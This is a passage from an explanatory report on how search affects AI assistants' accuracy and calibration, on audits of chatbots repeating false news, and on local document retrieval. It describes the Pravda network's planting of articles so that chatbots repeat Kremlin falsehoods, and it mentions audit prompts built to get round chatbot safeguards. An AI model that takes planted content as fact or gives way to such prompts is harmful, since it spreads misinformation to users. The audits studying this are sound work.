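Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer cleaner evidence in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They tested a model with 3 billion parameters, which would run on almost any recent laptop, in three conditions: without tools, with a search tool, and with a search tool after further training that made it better at searching. They then looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three conditions, so any rise in confidence was unjustified. On one set of questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without search to 0.90 with it and 0.95 after the training.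 On another, it rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and then 0.97.

A tool that runs program code had the opposite effect. On mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from about 0.97 without the tool to between 0.87 and 0.89 after training with it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives, since running code returns a definite result that can ground the model's reasoning, whereas search results are noisy and ambiguous. When they rewarded a model during training for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers, calibration error fell by up to 68%.

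Search can also improve calibration. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which it did so on general questions. In *TimeSeek*'s own tests, search helped with forecasts about the economy and sport, but often made no difference or made forecasts worse in politics and in science and technology. Until a developer has checked a particular model's calibration with search on, high confidence after a search is weak evidence that the answer is right.

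### Searching only when unsure

The confidence a model states before searching may still be useful, even if its confidence afterwards is unreliable. Kale simulated a rule in which the model first gives a closed-book answer with a confidence, and searches only if that confidence is below a threshold. The rule did better than searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions, and accuracy peaked before every question triggered a search. The rule would suit an assistant that is offline by default, since most questions would never leave the computer.

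In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested the idea more strictly on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their signal was the probability the model assigned to the words of its closed-book answer. They set the thresholds on one group of questions and measured accuracy on another, whereas Kale varied the threshold on the same questions that supplied the scores. They also compared the rule with simple policies that read no more text on average, such as fetching one passage for a random half of the questions.

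The rule worked best when lookups were limited. On trivia questions with a good source of passages, Qwen3-8B scored 54.1% alone and 77.7% with one passage. Fetching a passage for a random half of the questions would give about 65.9%. Fetching one for the half on which the model was least confident scored 7.5 points higher. Across the seven combinations of model, questions and source studied most closely, this gain ranged from 1 to 7.5 points. A user who wants to limit how many queries leave the computer faces much the same constraint.

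With no limit on lookups, the possible gain depends on how much harm retrieval does. Suppose that retrieval turns a share *r* of all answers from wrong to right, and a share *h* from right to wrong:

- Always retrieving changes accuracy by *r* − *h*.
- A perfect rule would collect *r* and avoid *h*.
- The perfect rule therefore beats always retrieving by *h*, and beats never retrieving by *r*.

Its advantage over the better of these two policies is the smaller of *r* and *h*. For Haiku, *r* was about 38% and *h* about 4%, so even perfect judgement about when to search would have raised its accuracy by only about 4 points, and the main benefit would have been fewer searches.

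Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when the source was a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. Adding five passages turned no more than 4% of answers from right to wrong, and the confidence rule gained almost nothing once the budget allowed a passage for every question. The result changed when the models searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where the top results were often unhelpful. On the trivia questions, five passages corrected 14.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers and made 13.2% wrong. The rule then skipped retrieval for 61% of questions and beat the best simple policy by 5 points. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 68.2% with no passages and 61.6% with five. Selective retrieval is therefore more useful when the search is poor or the model already knows a lot.

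The rule adds a delay because the model has to write a closed-book answer first. For Qwen3-8B, this took about 107 milliseconds on the trivia questions, while fetching one Wikipedia passage and answering from it took 132, so the rule saves time only if it skips most searches. On a local machine the extra step reveals nothing to anyone, and a user who cares about privacy might accept the delay.

### When confidence is a poor trigger

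Many assistants have no access to the model's internal probabilities, so they have to prompt it for a confidence score. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested this form of the rule on gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models. The model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence was at least 70, the software kept the answer. Otherwise it supplied more passages, up to three times. The questions came from collections that require combining facts from several articles.

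On HotpotQA, the easier collection, gpt-oss-120b scored 51.6% with no passages and 78.2% with one batch for every question. With the confidence rule it scored 70.7%, because its stated confidence was too high and it received only 0.44 batches per question on average. The rule helped Mistral Small 4 much less. That model answered 39% of questions correctly without passages, yet nearly always stated a confidence of at least 70, so the rule almost never fetched any. It scored 42.1% with the rule, against 66.6% with one batch for every question.

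Chhikara then corrected the stated confidence using the models' past accuracy, so that 70 meant roughly a 70% chance of being right before any retrieval. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy to 78.7%, about the same as always fetching once, but it needed 1.43 batches per question and left 11.5% of the questions without a final answer. On MuSiQue, the harder collection, all three models answered fewer questions correctly after the correction because they withheld so many answers. Chhikara points out that a model's confidence estimates whether its current answer is right, while the decision to search depends on whether the next search would improve that answer. The passages included some known to support the right answer, so searching would probably help less with a real search engine.

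For the smallest models, even the internal probabilities may carry little information. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) covers models that fit on consumer hardware, with at most 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and test, the models put nearly all the probability on a single option at each step, so their average uncertainty was effectively zero. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed in meaning gave a better signal. Dong and colleagues, however, got a useful signal from Qwen3-8B's probabilities, perhaps because their rule only has to rank answers, and tiny differences can be enough to do that.

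Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Search, Do not Guess* that very small models should always search. Qwen3-1.7B searched less than larger models in the same family, although it stored less knowledge, and often made up the missing facts. Liu and colleagues trained it on examples in which the model looked up every fact it needed. Its score on HotpotQA rose from 42.3 to 57.6, close to the 58.2 of the 8-billion-parameter model without this training. When the trained models had to answer the 5% of search queries with the highest model confidence from memory, scores fell by 4.8 or 9.0 points, depending on the training method, compared with 0.3 for Qwen3-32B.

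The comparison is not quite fair to the small models, because Liu and colleagues had just trained them, but not Qwen3-32B, never to rely on memory. Each question also required several lookups, so one bad guess could make every later step wrong. The result is still a reason not to let a model of this size decide for itself when to skip a search.

A more basic problem with the confidence rule is that a model of any size can be confident in an outdated answer because its training data supported it. Kale tested the rule only on facts that were fixed before the cutoff, and the collections used by Dong and by Chhikara do not single out facts that have changed since training. Low confidence can reveal a fact that a model never learned properly, but it gives little warning that an answer is out of date. The decision to search should therefore also depend on the question, and questions about office-holders,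 prices, laws and drug safety should trigger a search however confident the model is.

### The same results, read to different depths

Walters and colleagues studied what happens after the search. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff the models' developers had reported. The facts include deaths, new clauses in American drug labels, companies' quarterly revenues, changes of company officers and footballers' transfers. Because each fact has an old value and a new one, the researchers could tell outdated answers from other errors.

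They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a light commercial model from OpenAI, with its own web search. Then, for each fact, they gave Luna and five open-weight models the same list of ten results from the search engine Brave, each with a title, address and snippet. They ran one of the five, Google's gemma-4-31b, both with and without a reasoning mode, which makes six open-weight configurations. The page with the right answer was missing from 62 of the 223 lists, so the researchers added it. A model could open pages from the list, but its query had no effect on the results. This set-up tests how well a model reads, without the bad queries that caused many of the failures in Kale's experiment.

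Search helped every model. When judging whether claims were accurate, the models scored between 46% and 58% without search, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Giving them all the same search results raised their scores by 27 to 42 points. The table shows each model's accuracy on direct questions, how often it searched without opening a page, and how often it gave an unfaithful citation, a link to a page that contradicts the answer.

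| Model | Correct, direct questions | Opened no page | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own web search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

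The model gpt-oss-20b, which has very little built-in knowledge, scored highest on direct questions. It opened at least one page in 92% of its searches. These scores exclude replies in which a model declined to answer, so they overstate how well cautious models perform.

Answers based on snippets alone were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Unfaithful citations fell from 6.4% to 2.3%. Part of this difference may be due to the models themselves rather than to opening pages, since qwen3-8b is one of the smallest and opened the fewest pages. The gap was much wider for sport, where 20.2% of the open-weight models' answers from snippets were stale, compared with 2.1% when the model cited a page it had opened, although there were only 48 such answers.

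Sport may have been so difficult because the snippets often named both the player's old club and the new one, and the model had to pick the current one. The new club appeared in the snippets for 72% of transfers and the old club for 70%. The top of the player's Wikipedia page usually shows which club is current.

Unfaithful citations mostly appeared with stale answers. When the researchers asked direct questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. A user who follows the link under a stale answer will therefore often find the correction, but many users are reassured by the link and do not click it.

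### The chief executive of PayPal

One failure by Luna, using its own search, shows how this happens. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's website, for Chriss's name and words about the company's leadership. It received 18 results but opened none. It then confirmed the claim and cited paypal.com, although Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on 1 March.

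Luna did search, and it chose a source that most people would trust. But its query included the name it was supposed to check, which favours pages about Chriss, and old articles stay on a company's website after the person they mention has left. The link may not count as an unfaithful citation, because the outdated article presumably supported the outdated answer. Using a neutral query such as "PayPal CEO", or checking the article's date, would have given Luna a better chance.

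### Putting the page in the prompt

Walters and colleagues tested more directly whether the lack of reading causes the errors. They asked the model whether each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 still played for the old club. In one condition the model had the usual list of results, and in the other the prompt already contained the athlete's current Wikipedia page.

With the list, gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page, but it accepted none when the page was in the prompt. gpt-oss-20b accepted the claim in 11 of 47 cases with the list and 1 of 50 with the page. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of reading depths, because the same model was tested on the same claims both times.

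The page helped qwen3-8b less. The model accepted 16 of 49 outdated claims with the list and 8 of 49 with the page, but only 1 of 50 without any evidence. That low count doesn't show that it had information about the transfers, because the right verdict was always "inaccurate" and a model that rejects most claims would do well by accident. The higher counts do show that search results can lead a small model to accept a false statement that it would otherwise have rejected.

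The researchers also tried repeating the whole prompt after each page a model opened, so that the question came after the evidence. They used this method to rerun 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts, and 41 succeeded. They reran only failures, so some of the 41 might have succeeded without the change. Still, developers of local assistants can make this change without retraining the model.

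### How the old answer can win inside the model

Some models give the old answer even with the right page in the prompt. To see why, Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as numbers, which it revises through a series of layers. Normally, only the last layer's numbers are converted into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, giving a rough estimate of the most probable word at each layer. The researchers used this and a related method, the Jacobian lens, on three open-weight models.

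Each prompt listed a few facts, including an athlete's old club, then asked which club the athlete played for. A second version also included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, the list named Newcastle United and the page named Barcelona. In the late layers of qwen3-8b, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 points and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, a relative gain of 21.55 for Barcelona. The model correctly answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle.

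The page still had an effect when the model failed. In qwen3-8b, averaged over the upper third of layers, it raised the new club's score by 9.5 when the model answered correctly and by 3.4 when it failed, and lowered the old club's score by 7.4 and 2.4 respectively. In the failures, the new club was typically ahead at the start of these layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

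These measurements describe the failure but don't prove what causes it, because the researchers did not change the internal numbers to see whether the answer changed. The lenses are also imprecise. Near the end of the stack, their readings matched the model's actual answer about 85% of the time. The prompt also stated the old club, so the conflict may be partly between two pieces of text, the old statement and the newer page, and not only between the page and what the model learned in training. Users create the same conflict when they ask about a claim that is out of date.

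The wider experiment has limits too. Luna was the only commercial model, and it is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 versions. Sport accounts for many of the worst results, and some other subjects have very few facts. Most prompts required the models to include a fixed line with the verdict, which made grading reliable but changed their behaviour. In a separate check without search, adding that line cut Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points, so ordinary conversations may produce more errors than these tests did.

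### A search rule and a reading habit

A local assistant can have one of these skills without the other. In Walters and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b opened a page in 97% of its searches. In Chhikara's tests, the same model stated such high confidence in its answers that a rule based on that confidence triggered too few searches, and it scored more than 7 points lower than when it always searched once. By contrast, Qwen3-8B's internal probabilities gave Dong and colleagues a useful trigger for retrieval, but the model opened no page in three quarters of its searches and sometimes kept the old answer after seeing the right page.

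The software around a model can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches with OpenAI's own tool, but in only 10% with the researchers' tool and shorter list of results, so training alone does not determine how much a model reads. The software for a local assistant could open the best result automatically and put its text into the prompt, as in the test with the 50 athletes. Stating today's date may also prompt more searches. Every prompt in Walters and colleagues' study gave the date, and Luna, using OpenAI's tool, searched for every changed fact. Kale's standard prompt gave no date, and GPT-5-mini did not search for one in eight of the changed facts. The models and questions also differed, so the date may not be the reason.

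Reading pages reduces privacy, since the assistant reveals its visit to the operator of every site it opens. A rule against unnecessary searches makes this easier to accept, because the assistant then contacts outside sites only for questions that need it. Careful reading also does not prevent errors if the page itself is false.

For the lithium question from earlier, an assistant needs both a rule that it always searches on drug-safety questions and the habit of reading beyond the snippets. A model may be certain about the tremor, so a rule based on confidence alone would not trigger a search for a recent warning. Walters and colleagues studied 62 drug-label changes and found the new wording in the snippets for only 5, so an assistant that stopped at the snippets would probably miss the warning too.

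## News audits: when searching brings in false claims

For the questions that Kale and Walters and colleagues used, the main danger on the web was outdated pages. News is harder because some people publish false stories on purpose, and a story can spread for days before anyone refutes it. More people are also asking chatbots about the news. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), a summary of the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, puts the share at 10%, up three percentage points in a year.

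NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, has tested leading chatbots on false news stories since 2024. Its 2025 results suggest that web search can make an assistant less reliable, the opposite of what the two experiments found.

### Ten false claims, three ways of asking

Each edition of the audit uses ten false claims spreading online at the time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts put every claim to every chatbot in three ways. In a neutral prompt, they ask about the claim without taking sides. In a leading prompt, they treat the claim as true and ask for more details. In a malicious prompt, they try to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for getting round its safeguards. With ten chatbots, this gives 300 responses.

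The analysts mark a response as a debunk if it refutes the claim, and as a non-response if the chatbot says, for instance, that it lacks the context to judge. They mark it as false if the chatbot repeats the claim, even if it also urges caution.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The share of false responses rose from 18% to 35% and debunks rose from 51% to 65%, as non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The fail rate in NewsGuard's press release (2025), which combines false responses and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%.

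Excluding non-responses, 26% of the chatbots' answers were false in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The answers got worse, but by much less than the headline suggests. Even this comparison may be unfair to the later chatbots, since the earlier ones could decline the prompts that were hardest for them.

Which year's chatbots served users better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose that a debunk is worth 1 point, a non-response 0 and a false answer −*c*. For every 100 prompts:

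- The 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18*c*.
- The 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35*c*.
- The scores are equal when *c* = 14/17, or about 0.82.

Anyone who thinks a false answer does as much harm as a debunk does good should narrowly prefer the chatbots that often declined.

### Did search cause the increase?

According to NewsGuard, the chatbots used to cite their knowledge cutoffs or avoid sensitive subjects, but began to answer everything once they had real-time search. They then relied on obscure websites, social media posts and AI-generated content farms, which they failed to distinguish from credible outlets. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes two separate changes that year, in which developers gave the chatbots web access and updated them to decline fewer prompts. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, and the audit cannot show which change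 produced the false answers.

Results from other editions make the size of the increase less certain. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that 90 of 300 responses (30%) were false in the first edition. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false responses out of 330 (28%) in June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20% for the following month.

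| Edition | False | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of false responses rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year that NewsGuard highlighted. Comparing the first edition with July 2025 would have shown a fall from 30% to 20%. The claims change with each edition, and 300 responses about ten claims are much weaker evidence than 300 responses about 300 claims, because one persuasive hoax can lead several chatbots to give false responses. The table is therefore much better evidence that chatbots stopped refusing to answer than that their rate of false responses doubled.

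Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's explanation. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim it was tested on in August 2024, but a year later it repeated nearly half of the claims in the test. Adding search cannot explain that change because Perplexity was already built around web search, but worse search results or a harder set of claims might.

Audit results also depend on the prompts. A leading prompt already contains the falsehood, so a chatbot can repeat it without searching, and a malicious prompt mainly tests whether the chatbot will comply. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on false stories about the Iran war. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports that Le Chat handled neutral questions far better than leading or malicious ones. A single average over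 all three kinds is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who just asks whether a story is true.

To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would have to give the same model the same prompts with search on and off, as Kale did with ordinary facts. It would also need to include some true stories that sound unlikely, because every claim in the audit is false and a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

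NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results too. It sells source ratings and data that AI developers can use as safeguards, and it now runs its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI. On the chatbot's promotional page, NewsGuard says that other models spread false claims 35% of the time on average in more than a year of monthly reviews. But 35% was the rate for August 2025, and every other edition in the table has a lower one. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary of that edition doesn't include rates.

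### The Pravda network

NewsGuard's main example of content planted for AI systems is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard argues that they do this to influence chatbots, not to win human readers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

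Researchers call the tactic LLM (large language model) grooming. The claims may end up in a model's parameters if a developer collects the articles as training data. If a search engine indexes the articles, an assistant can also find them in a lookup the same day. They only have to appear in the search results, and need no hidden instructions to the model. A local assistant without lookup is exposed only through training.

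In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 responses. Only 21 of these (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four responses cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support a falsehood.

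Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts and those based on the obscure stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, topics on which credible sources have published little or nothing. They would expect Pravda's sites to appear across all kinds of prompts if it had groomed the models successfully. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

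NewsGuard replies to such criticism that it tests claims while they are spreading, and that more debunks are online by the time others test them. This is a fair point about the five borrowed prompts, since NewsGuard had already published its findings on them. But it does not explain why the newly written prompts produced so few false answers. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, and they tested on a single day.

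The two explanations also overlap. Publishing thousands of articles on a subject that nobody else covers is an effective way to exploit a data void, whether or not the publisher was targeting chatbots. Lawfare describes how stories from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread so widely that they eventually appear in search results. Under either explanation, lookup is riskiest when a user asks a very specific question about an event that few reliable outlets have covered.

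### Ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on more typical news questions than those about Russian hoaxes. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists rated 2,709 responses without being told which assistant had written them.

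They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, and included missing links and links to pages that did not support the answer. Gemini accounted for many of these, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 15 to 24% for the others. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant problems falls to about 34%. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22% of their responses.

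Many of the errors involved outdated information rather than planted falsehoods. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope in some answers. One Copilot answer did so while also giving the date of his death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article.

Refusals had become rare in this study too, at 17 of 3,113 questions. But compared with a smaller BBC study six months earlier, the share of the BBC's own responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the questions and product versions differed, but it does show that answers can improve while refusals become rarer.

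The study has weaknesses. Every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. The journalists worked for those broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for audiences. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

A similar 2026 study by Forum AI used more than 3,100 news questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave about elections contained at least one factual error.

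### Chatbots, search engines and fact-checks in 2026

People who don't ask a chatbot may well use a search engine, which can also return false stories. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR worked on an experiment that included a comparison of the two. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. Six web-connected chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

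The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. The chatbots' score was better than the 65% of August 2025, but this is not evidence of improvement because the experiment left out malicious prompts and tested fewer chatbots.

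NPR's analysis of Claude offers some support for NewsGuard's explanation. State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. But the stories it failed to debunk may have been those with the fewest reliable sources, in which case the data void would be the underlying problem.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested what happens to AI assistants' answers when a reliable source appears. From February 2026, its reporters asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing and again afterwards. Full Fact (2026) identified 39 major errors in the first five months. After publication, every model that had said a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window was real gave a correct answer. Grok and one Gemini model cited the charity's work when they corrected other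 answers. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its count. Still, asking the same question before and after an article appears tests the web's contribution more directly than comparing chatbots from one year to the next. Web lookup let some of the assistants correct a false answer within days, which a model without it could not have done.

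### The same questions without the internet

A local assistant without lookup cannot pick up a hoax that began after its training data was collected. It should answer a neutral question about such a hoax by saying that it has no information about the event, which NewsGuard would score as a non-response. If it answered all 30 prompts that way, its rate of false claims would be zero, but its broader fail rate would be 100% because that rate also counts non-responses.

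Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b declined only about a third of questions about events after its effective cutoff. If a prompt contains a false premise, such a model might accept it and invent supporting details. It might also reject a true story. When two broadcasters in the EBU study asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini gave one of these broadcasters no sources, and a model without lookup could easily make the same mistake.

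For older hoaxes, the training data may contain both the false story and its refutation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others have found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers, according to NPR. An offline model may therefore debunk a well-known hoax from several years ago but give no useful answer about one from last week.

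A local assistant can also search a restricted part of the web. NewsGuard AI answers only from sites that NewsGuard considers generally reliable, chosen from an inventory of more than 12,000. The software around a local model could apply a similar list chosen by the user. This would keep out most planted pages, but also any good source the user had missed. In the first hours of a story, the listed sites may have published nothing about it, and the assistant would then need to say so instead of answering from memory.

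## Searching a local collection instead of the web

An assistant that searches only a list of trusted sites still has to go online. A user who wants nothing to leave the computer can store the documents there and have the assistant search them instead. The assistant can then find only what the user has stored, and those copies can become outdated. *As We May Search*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, measures how well such a system works on ordinary laptops.

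### From a folder of files to an answer

A plain keyword search misses passages that use different words. Someone who asks about shaky hands may have a hospital letter that mentions only "tremor". Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, help find such passages. A small neural network called an embedding model computes them, and developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The embedding model that Zerhoudi and colleagues used turns a short text into 384 numbers. It has 22 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model.

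A local search system uses embeddings as follows:

1. The software splits each document into passages, often of about a paragraph, because a single embedding loses much of the detail in a long text.
2. The embedding model computes a list of numbers for each passage, and the software stores the lists in an index.
3. When the user asks a question, the same model turns it into a list of 384 numbers, *q*.
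4. The software compares *q* with each passage's list *p* by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results: *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*₃₈₄*p*₃₈₄. If all the lists have the same overall length, a higher sum means a closer match.
5. The software puts the best-matching passages into the language model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

An exact index compares the question with every passage. An approximate index links each passage to some of the passages most similar to it. The software follows these links to passages that are closer to the question, checking only a small part of the collection. This saves time in a large collection, but the software sometimes misses the best passage.

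### From a thousand passages to a million

Zerhoudi and colleagues built eight collections from MS MARCO, a public set of short web passages with matching questions. They searched each collection with 200 questions on an Apple M1 laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

They scored the results with nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality that covers only the first ten results. A relevant passage in position *i* is worth 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points. Dividing the total by the points for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. If only one passage in the collection is relevant, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if it is not in the first ten.

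| Passages | Embeddings | Keywords | Combined | Preparation time, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 2.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.969 | 0.711 | 0.903 | 22.6 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.849 | 3.2 minutes |
| 500,000 | 0.789 | 0.448 | 0.734 | 31.6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.736 | 0.409 | 0.680 | 47.5 minutes |

With a million passages, the first ten results still included 87% of the relevant ones, so part of the fall came from relevant passages ranking lower. This matters for an assistant that gives its model only the first few results.

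Computing the embeddings took nearly all the preparation time, but the software can save and reuse them. Searching a million passages then took about 41 milliseconds with an exact index and 11 milliseconds with an approximate one, which had a ranking score of 0.719. A basic laptop without a separate graphics processor got the same ranking scores but took 18 minutes, instead of 3, to prepare 100,000 passages.

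Keyword search did much worse than embeddings in this test, but it is still useful for exact terms. On two collections of scientific and medical abstracts, combining the two methods did slightly better than using embeddings alone, scoring 0.651 against 0.640 on one and 0.803 against 0.784 on the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to specialised terms such as drug names, which a general embedding model may not represent well. Combining the methods would probably also help with searching a folder of medical letters and leaflets.

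### Answers from a local model and a cloud model

To test complete answers, Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a collection of 10,000 Wikipedia passages for each of 300 questions. They gave the five best passages to four local models and to GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. Only 147 questions had a reference answer, so they used the other 153 only to measure speed.

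Qwen2.5 7B, the largest local model tested, scored 56% and took about 4 seconds per answer. GPT-4o mini scored 60% and took 0.9 seconds. Two smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, scored 51% and 53%. Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored only 10%, apparently because it often hedged or declined to answer. The choice of model can therefore matter more than whether it runs locally.

A gap of 4 points is about six questions out of 147, and chance alone could move each score by about 8 points in either direction. The question count is also in doubt, because none of the five published scores matches a whole number of questions out of 147, while all of them match one out of 300. The study therefore cannot show whether Qwen was behind, or by how much. GPT-4o mini is also a modest standard by late 2026, so a small gap to it is little evidence of how Qwen compares with the best commercial models.

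### Is the limit scope or quality?

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that "the real tradeoff is scope rather than quality", meaning that a local system is limited by what it can search rather than how well it searches. They consider local search viable for up to 100,000 documents, where they say it achieves over 91% of "remote-equivalent quality".

They are clearly right that scope is a limit, since no ranking method can find last month's drug warning in a folder that doesn't contain it. The claim about quality has weaker support because the study did not measure the ranking quality of any remote search system. The 91% therefore appears to be just the local score of 0.910 expressed as a percentage.

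The threshold of 100,000 documents also covers fewer files than it seems to, because the "documents" in the test were short passages. The researchers cite a finding that knowledge workers keep between 30,000 and 190,000 files to show that the threshold covers a typical user. If a file splits into ten passages on average, 100,000 files make a million passages, and at that size the score was 0.736. Many files on a computer contain no useful text, though, which would reduce the number of passages.

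Personal files may also be harder to tell apart than the test passages. The researchers filled each collection with randomly chosen passages, most of which were presumably unrelated to the question. A patient's folder might hold ten blood-test reports that differ only in their dates and values. Their embeddings would be very similar, and comparing them wouldn't favour the latest report, so the software would also have to sort or filter by date.

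The subject of a collection can matter more than its size. Embedding search scored 0.640 on about 5,000 scientific abstracts and 0.545 on 10,000 financial passages, both below its score on a million web passages. Scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable, but a small, specialised collection will not necessarily score 0.9.

Every collection in the scaling test also contained the passages that answered the questions. In real use, a limited collection may not contain the answer, but the software will still return the closest passages it has. If the model doesn't detect that these passages don't answer the question, it may give a wrong answer and cite a real document as its source.

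### How old a stored copy can get

A user can search more material by downloading a reference work, such as an offline copy of Wikipedia, but the index can take up a lot of space. An embedding of 384 numbers, at 4 bytes each, takes 1,536 bytes. A copy with five million articles, with each article split into ten passages, would need about 77 gigabytes for the embeddings alone. Computing them at the M1 laptop's speed would take about 40 hours. A publisher could save users this computation by including ready-made embeddings with the text.

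The age of the copy depends on three intervals:

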